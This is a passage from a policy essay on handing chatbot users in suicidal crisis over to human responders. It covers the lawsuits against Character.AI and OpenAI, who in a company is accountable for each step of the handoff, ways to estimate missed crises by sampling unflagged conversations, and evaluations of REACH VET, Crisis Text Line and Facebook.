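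Parental alerts and OpenAI's Trusted Contact are like the lighthouse. A parent who has linked accounts may watch a child less closely, trusting that an alert will come. If the company knows its alerts are running hours late, it should tell parents, as the Coast Guard should have warned sailors. The rule is less useful to a user who never knew that software was scanning the conversation. That person did not rely on the scanning, so they would have to show that it made their situation worse.

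This rule may seem to penalise companies for monitoring. A company that looks for crises makes a promise and creates a record of missed flags, and a future plaintiff can use both against it. A company that never looks avoids this risk. Early internet services faced a similar problem. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. An earlier court had ruled for CompuServe because it did not review what it carried. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that moderate in good faith.

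Monitoring carries its own legal risk. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

Companies are losing the choice not to look for crises, though. New York already requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and all 12 state laws require some form of detection. A company can also limit the responsibility it takes on by describing honestly what it does. "We try to review within an hour, but may take longer at night" gives people less reason to rely on the company than a promise to alert a parent whenever a child is in danger. The incentive not to look remains strongest for human review, which most of these laws do not require.

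### Where the lawsuits stand

No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot company must bring in a human when a user is suicidal. The first prominent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended before reaching that point. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the platform had no mechanism for notifying an adult.

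Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, that product liability law does not cover a service, and that Garcia had not identified any duty the law recognises. The July 2026 slides *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* reproduce these arguments. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the defective design and failure-to-warn claims to proceed. The parties settled before she reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

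*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns escalation more directly. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). They also point out that ChatGPT blocks requests for copyrighted material, and say OpenAI chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They are suing for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

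OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If both accounts are accurate, the software detected the danger and made many referrals, but no human followed up. The court would then have to decide whether the referrals were enough.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The court's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, and a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

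One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon in April 2026. Habib alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Both steps go beyond a referral. Alerting emergency services would also require a system that can find the right service in another country, and OpenAI's policy is not to report self-harm to the police.

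Other suits concern violence. One federal case involves a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it while related state cases went ahead, partly because claims about violence to a third party differ from claims about suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge may be harder for the company to defend because OpenAI had already flagged the user involved.

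Courts can also act before anyone dies. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her won a temporary order that kept his account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order lasted only until a hearing in May and did not settle what OpenAI owed her.

Eight state attorneys general took a different route when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Under this theory, which does not require a special relationship, a company may break the law by advertising alerts that seldom arrive.

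### When the wrong person gets the blame

Whatever the courts decide about the company, someone will also ask which person made the mistake. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to an automated system often gets the blame for its failure unfairly, despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

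One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had jammed open. Much of the blame went to the operators who misread the situation. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude had to make sense of conflicting readings.

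The human overseeing an automated system is sometimes partly to blame when it fails. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber also had some control, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

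A crisis reviewer is in a similar position, because the reviewer's name is on the decision. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake only if they had four things:

- Time to read the conversation and think about it, without a quota that punishes slow cases.
- Information, including earlier flags about the same user and any gaps in what the system shows.
- Authority to send a notice or overrule the software without first persuading a manager.
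- Training in the kind of case they got wrong, including rare ones such as threats to other people.

A reviewer who had 30 seconds per case did not really make the decisions recorded under their name. Likewise, an operations manager who cannot hire anyone does not have the authority to fix a staffing shortage.

### One accountable party for each step

A company can avoid much of this unfairness by deciding in advance who is responsible for each step. The table below shows one way to do this. It splits bringing in a human into three parts, because staffing the queue, reading the case and delivering the notice can fail separately.

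| Step | Accountable party | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Head of product | Tell users in advance who may read their messages and what may follow |
| Detection | Head of safety engineering | Set the classifier's cut-off and correct known misses |
| Triage | Clinical director | Define the urgency levels and make sure urgent cases come first |
| Staffing | Head of review operations | Have enough reviewers at every hour, and a backup when the queue grows |
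| Review | Reviewer who opens the case | Read it carefully, decide and record the reason |
| Delivery | Head of notifications | Confirm that the notice arrived, and try another route if nobody responds |
| Action | Crisis centre or clinic that accepts the case | Assess the user and act under its own professional rules |
| Follow-up | Case manager | Keep the case open until someone confirms the user is safe or another service takes over |

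Being accountable here means answering for the step, even if other people do most of the work. Each party needs a deputy for nights and holidays. Friends and parents are not in the table because they have no professional duty. When a friend receives the handoff, the case manager has to find out what happened.

In an invented example, Daniel has named his sister as his trusted contact. At 2 a.m. he tells a chatbot that he will kill himself before morning. The classifier immediately flags the message, and the system rates it urgent. The chatbot gives him a crisis line number and says it may notify his sister. Daniel attempts suicide at 5 a.m. A reviewer opens the case at 7 a.m. and sends the notice six minutes later. His sister reads it at 7:20 and calls an ambulance. Daniel survives with lasting injuries.

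The reviewer did nothing wrong, although the log shows a five-hour delay next to their name. They had the time, information, authority and training to decide, and they made the right decision within minutes of seeing the case.

The delay came from the queue. Thirty flags were ahead of Daniel's, and the only reviewer on duty took ten minutes on each. Only two were urgent, so if the queue had put urgent cases first, the reviewer would have reached Daniel's at about 2:20. The clinical director is responsible for that failure, because they defined an urgent level but never made sure that it changed the order.

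The head of review operations is responsible for staffing. To start Daniel's review within an hour without changing the order of the queue, the company would have needed five reviewers on duty, since each reviews six cases an hour. If the head of operations had asked for five and the finance director had refused, the finance director would be responsible instead, because he or she had the authority. Putting urgent cases first would have been enough for Daniel, but the other people in the queue would still have waited up to five hours.

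If his sister's phone had been on silent until 7 a.m., a notice sent at 2:26 would have gone unread, and an earlier review alone would have changed nothing. The head of notifications would then have to explain why the system did not try something else after 15 minutes without a reply, such as offering Daniel a counsellor in the same chat. In court, Daniel would have to prove that a step the company should have taken would probably have prevented his injuries. Mondaq notes that causation and proof remain central in these cases.

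The chatbot's message could also strengthen Daniel's claim. It told him that his sister might hear from the company, and he may have waited for her instead of calling the crisis line. If so, he relied on help that the company had offered.

### Who should pay

The table shows who in the company is responsible for each failure, but who compensates Daniel is a legal question. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay even if no one proved it was careless. Daniel would not need to find out who forgot to sort the queue, and the company would have a direct financial reason to fix the problem.

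Deciding what the company would be strictly liable for is difficult. Suppose 100 people a year die by suicide after telling a chatbot about their thoughts, and a perfect handoff would have saved ten of them. A company that had to pay for all 100 deaths would pay for 90 it could not have prevented. It might respond by banning suicidal users or sending the police to everyone who mentions suicide. Strict liability makes more sense for mechanical failures, such as an alert that the system recorded as sent but never delivered. Those are easy to identify, and only the company can prevent them.

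Shared liability divides the cost by fault. This seems fair when a clinic or an outside review firm contributed to the harm, but it can leave the injured person without full compensation. Suppose a jury awards Daniel $2 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the company and 40% to a firm that supplies its reviewers. If the firm is bankrupt and each defendant pays only its own share, he receives $1.2 million. Shared liability also rewards the company for involving more people who can take some of the blame. A rule like the EU's would reduce both problems by making the company pay Daniel in full and recover the firm's share itself.

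A safe harbour would protect a company from liability if it follows a set standard. California eventually gave therapists one. Under section 43.92 of its Civil Code, a therapist can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Therapists therefore know what the duty requires, which *Tarasoff* alone had left vague. A safe harbour would also let AI companies monitor for crises without fearing that every missed flag would lead to a lawsuit.

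But a safe harbour is only as good as the standard companies must meet to qualify for it. The California Legislature made the duties in SB 243 additional to those under other laws, so a company that complies can still face a negligence claim. That was wise, because a safe harbour based on referrals alone would have defeated Daniel's claim, since he received a crisis line number at 2 a.m. A better standard would cover every step in the table, set time limits that apply at night, and let outsiders test whether the company meets them. People who do not work for the companies would also need to write it, because those companies already lobby hard over definitions.

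Nobody has written such a standard yet. Until someone does, the best approach is probably negligence as the general rule, with strict liability when the company's system fails to deliver a promised alert. The company would be answerable to the user for the whole chain. Once a tested standard exists, meeting it could create a presumption that the company took reasonable care, but an injured user should still be able to rebut it, for example by showing that the company knew its night queue had a five-hour wait.

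## Checking that the handoff works

To know whether a handoff works, a company has to follow people from their first message to whatever happens afterwards, because good results at one step can hide a failure at the next. In the invented case of Daniel, the company would have discovered its five-hour night queue earlier if it had tracked how long urgent users waited at 2 a.m.

### Measures for each step

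| Step | What to record | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of users with a linked parent, a named contact or a crisis line in their country | A contact may have changed their phone number |
| Flags | Number per week, by type of danger and by language | A rise may mean more crises or a lower cut-off |
| Confirmation | Share of flags that reviewers confirm | It improves if the company raises the cut-off and misses more people |
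| Time to a human | Time from the message to the first human reading, and to the first human contact | An average hides the worst nights |
| Reaching help | Share of users who spoke to someone who could help | A click on a crisis line number is not a conversation |
| Harm from false alarms | Complaints, contacts removed after a notice, police visits that found no danger | Many people who are harmed never complain |
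| Later outcomes | Safety, treatment, suicide attempts and deaths over the following days and months | The people nobody can reach may have done worst |

Coverage is the first thing to check because the later steps can only help people the handoff covers. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains, for example, that ChatGPT's parental alerts do nothing for teenagers whose parents have not linked accounts.

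Many chat services answer messages in order of arrival, which delays urgent ones, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a team using a crisis detector called CMD-1 cut response times from more than ten hours to ten minutes. A company should report the slowest 5% of cases as well as the average time to a human, since a ten-minute average could include someone who waited all night.

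A company will find it harder to learn whether users reached help, because the crisis line holds that information. The company could put an anonymous one-time code in each referral and ask the line how many codes it received. Asking users later is easier but less reliable. In the Koko trial, fewer than half replied.

Test accounts can reveal failures that none of these records show. Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT 450 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers' accounts. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, but the testers received only two parental alerts (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026). Conversations of up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts triggered no alerts.

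OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Two alerts for 251 prompts does not mean the system caught fewer than 1% of crises, because one alert could cover many prompts and a parent need not hear about everything that warrants a crisis line number. But the test did measure what a parent would have received, which a classifier's accuracy figures do not. To find the step that failed, OpenAI would have to trace the test conversations through its own logs.

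### Estimating the crises nobody flagged

Suppose a system screens a million conversations in a week and flags 20,000, and reviewers confirm 1,200 of those as true crises. PPV is 6%, but sensitivity also depends on how many crises the system missed. Missing 50 would make sensitivity 96%, while missing 1,200 would make it 50%. Reviewers can't tell these cases apart from the flagged conversations alone.

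The company therefore has to read some of the conversations it did not flag. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find three true crises. Each sampled conversation represents 98, so an estimated 3 × 98, or 294, crises were missed. With 1,200 true crises flagged, estimated sensitivity is 1,200/1,494, or about 80%.

But three is a small number, and another sample might easily have contained one or six. The standard method for counts of rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the long-run average per sample. Multiplying by 98 gives 61 to 859 missed crises, so sensitivity could be from 58% to 95%.

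The company can narrow this range without reading more conversations by sampling more heavily where missed crises are likely. Most missed crises should have scores just below the classifier's cut-off. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 42,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores and 8,000 of the other 938,000, and find 14 crises in the first group and none in the second. Each conversation they read in the first group represents 21 in that group, so the estimate is again 14 × 21, or 294. The table compares the two methods and shows what happens if the company continues for ten weeks with similar results.

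| Sample | Crises found | Estimated missed per week | 95% interval | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, random | 3 | 294 | 61–859 | 58–95% |
| One week, more near the cut-off | 14 near, 0 elsewhere | 294 | 161–770 | 61–88% |
| Ten weeks, random | 30 | 294 | 198–420 | 74–86% |
| Ten weeks, more near the cut-off | 140 near, 1 elsewhere | 306 | 258–381 | 76–82% |

Over one week, sampling more heavily near the cut-off makes the interval about a quarter shorter than random sampling would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring conversations. Even if a sample of 8,000 of them contains no crises, there could still be more than 400 among all 938,000. Over ten weeks that uncertainty shrinks, and the interval is just over half as long as with random sampling, assuming that neither the classifier nor the rate of crises changes much.

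Reviewers find many more crises in conversations near the cut-off, but if they read only those, they will never find guarded users whose messages the classifier scored as plainly harmless, and the company will not know how many such users there are.

Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If they wrongly called one in every 1,000 harmless conversations a crisis, they would add about ten false crises to the three real ones in the random sample, and the estimate would rise from 294 to about 1,270. A second person should therefore check every crisis found in the sample. Reviewers may also miss real crises because they are so rare in the sample, which would make the system look better than it is. Seeded cases would show how often reviewers miss them.

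Sampling also intrudes on users' privacy, because reviewers read thousands of conversations that gave no cause for concern. The company should tell users that their conversations may be reviewed, and remove names and other identifying details before reviewers see them. It still needs a way to trace the user and should review the sample quickly, because a reviewer who finds someone in danger has to act.

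Once the company has estimated how many crises it missed, it can calculate the share of all users in crisis who spoke to a counsellor. Suppose 300 of the 1,200 users with confirmed crises did. That is 25% of the confirmed cases but only 20% of everyone estimated to be in crisis, and the true share could be as low as 15%.

### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has made the most thorough attempt to measure a whole handoff, although it used patients' records rather than conversations. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has run a statistical model every month on the records of everyone who recently used VA health care. The model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, about 6,000 people nationally. A coordinator alerts each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's treatment and contacts them.

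*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reported how many patients got through each step.

| Share of patients identified | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the case | 86.6% | 97.9% |
| Clinician acknowledged the case | 50.5% | 90.7% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46.1% | 87.5% |
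| Someone tried to contact the patient | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| Someone reached the patient | 32.0% | 60.7% |

At first, REACH VET lost most patients between the coordinator and the clinician, so a better model would not have helped them. By October 2020, providers had contacted 98% of identified patients and evaluated their care, according to *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*.

The model tends to flag patients at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, so comparing them before and after they were flagged would not be enough to show whether acting on the flags helped. McCarthy and colleagues therefore also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, when nobody acted on the results, and followed patients who ranked just below the top 0.1% in both periods. The table gives the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt from the six months before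 identification to the six months after.

| | Top 0.1% | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| With the programme (2017–18) | −10 points | −4 points |
| Before the programme (2014–15) | −7 points | −3 points |

Most of the ten-point fall also occurred when REACH VET did not exist, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the programme's effect as ten points. The top group improved by six points more than the group just below it during the programme and by four points more beforehand, so the programme's estimated effect is two points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to five points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Patients in the programme were also more likely to get a new safety plan and had fewer psychiatric admissions.

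Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) analysed 266,246 patient records in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* and found no significant association between the program and suicide up to two years later. The two-year result is compatible with anything from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. They estimated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. A chatbot company that waited for proof of fewer deaths before judging its handoff might wait many years.

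REACH VET also shows that looking only at flagged cases can be misleading. The patients it flagged, those in the top 0.1% of predicted risk, died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients. But *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reports an average of 179 suicides a month among all patients, of which only 3.4 were in the flagged group, so the model missed 98.1%. When attempts were counted as well as deaths, it still missed 85.5%.

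Harris and colleagues did not need to sample unflagged patients because the VA has cause-of-death records for all of them. They could also check accuracy for particular groups, and found that the model missed 82.4% of suicides among veterans involved with the criminal justice system. These checks matter because a model may work less well for some groups than others. REACH VET has been criticized for its treatment of women, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes an updated model that the VA has since developed, with 650 predictors. The older accuracy figures may not apply to it.

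### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteer counsellors answer text messages, uses software to decide whom they answer first. When the service started in 2013, the software looked for 50 words, such as "suicide", in a person's opening messages and moved anyone who used one to the top of the queue, so it gave priority to a texter who wrote "I'm not suicidal, just depressed". A later model learned from conversations that counsellors had rated as high risk. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, it cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%, according to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*.

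The charity also gives the model's accuracy as 90.2%, which means little without the base rate. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, a post from around 2018, is more informative. It reports that a newer model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and that the service could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes.

Because the software only ranks texters, counsellors eventually speak to those it rated as low risk, and the counsellors' own ratings reveal many of its misses. But texters who give up before a counsellor answers may never be rated, and the software is more likely to have placed them low in the queue. In the original system, flagged conversations also appeared in orange, which could have influenced how counsellors rated them.

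All these figures come from the charity itself and cover nothing after the conversation ended. They show that people at high risk got an answer sooner, which is valuable, but not whether those people were safer a week later.

### Facebook

Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicidal posts in 2017. Its system uses the words of a post, the comments on it and the time of day. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) explains that trained reviewers read what the system flags, and can show the user sources of support or contact the local authorities. In less than a year, the company worked with emergency services on more than 1,000 "wellness checks". WHYY's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* cites 3,500 reports over the first year.

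Neither number shows how many of those people were in danger, how many were safe and frightened by a police officer at the door, or how many were hospitalized against their will. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no public research on the system's accuracy or effectiveness. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page says such checks have saved lives but gives no outcome figures.

Mason Marks, a legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that Facebook could not tell whether a flagged user went on to attempt suicide, so it trained its software on reviewers' decisions. To reduce false alarms, engineers used posts that other users had reported but reviewers had dismissed. If those reviewers were wrong about a certain kind of post, the software would learn the same mistake, and fewer such posts would reach anyone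 who could correct it.

The psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett called for Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent, CBS News reported. John Draper, who ran the national crisis line, praised the company's efforts, though the line had received funding from Facebook (Advisory Board, 2019). Toomey argues in *On Social Suicide Prevention* that regulating the algorithm like medicine is misguided and alarmist. Even if he is right, Facebook would not have had to become a health care provider to publish how many wellness checks found someone in danger.

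### Trials that do not leave people without help

Measurements of a running system rarely show whether the handoff caused an improvement. A trial can, but a company cannot ethically withhold help from a group of suicidal users for comparison. Everyone in the trial should get at least the help they would have had outside it.

One acceptable design compares two forms of handoff when nobody knows which is better. Half of the users could get a crisis line number and a question about what makes it hard to call, and the other half could be offered a counsellor in the same chat. If 10% of users reach a human with one form and 15% with the other, a trial would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,200 confirmed crises a week, the company could enrol them in under two weeks. A trial that measured deaths would need far more people.

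A staggered rollout suits a service that cannot start everywhere at once. If a company can hire only enough counsellors to add one region a month, it can randomize the order of the regions and compare those that have the service with those still waiting. The shortage of counsellors, not the research, causes the wait. Comparing regions in the same month also keeps the effect of a new chatbot model or a seasonal change from being mistaken for an effect of the service. REACH VET went national within months, which is partly why its evaluators had to use patients from an earlier period for comparison.

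A company can also compare users just above an escalation threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly as ill. This requires no change to anyone's care, but it measures the effect of escalation only for people near the threshold, so it would be of little use for judging the effect on someone with a suicide plan for tonight.

Random assignment is much harder to defend for police visits, because an unnecessary visit can do serious harm and someone could die if police aren't sent when needed. An independent committee that includes people who have been suicidal should review the plan for any trial and have the power to stop the trial. Users should be able to give or refuse consent when they set up their account, because it is hard to consider a research consent form carefully during a crisis.

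### What outsiders can see

Current US law requires companies to report very little of this information. California will require a count of referral notices, which a company could double by showing the notice to people who do not need it. Companies may publish more voluntarily. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to Chakarian.

Researchers outside the companies can test chatbots with simulated users and check whether an alert arrives. They cannot see how many flags reviewers dismiss, how long real users wait at night, how many contacts open a notice, or what police find when they follow up a referral. They also cannot read unflagged conversations, so they cannot estimate how many crises a system misses.

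An independent auditor could draw the random sample, review it inside the company's systems and publish only the totals, since publishing the conversations would be an unacceptable breach of privacy. The company should not choose the sample itself, because leaving out a few difficult conversations could change the result. In the one-week random sample, removing one missed crisis would cut the estimated number missed from 294 to 196.
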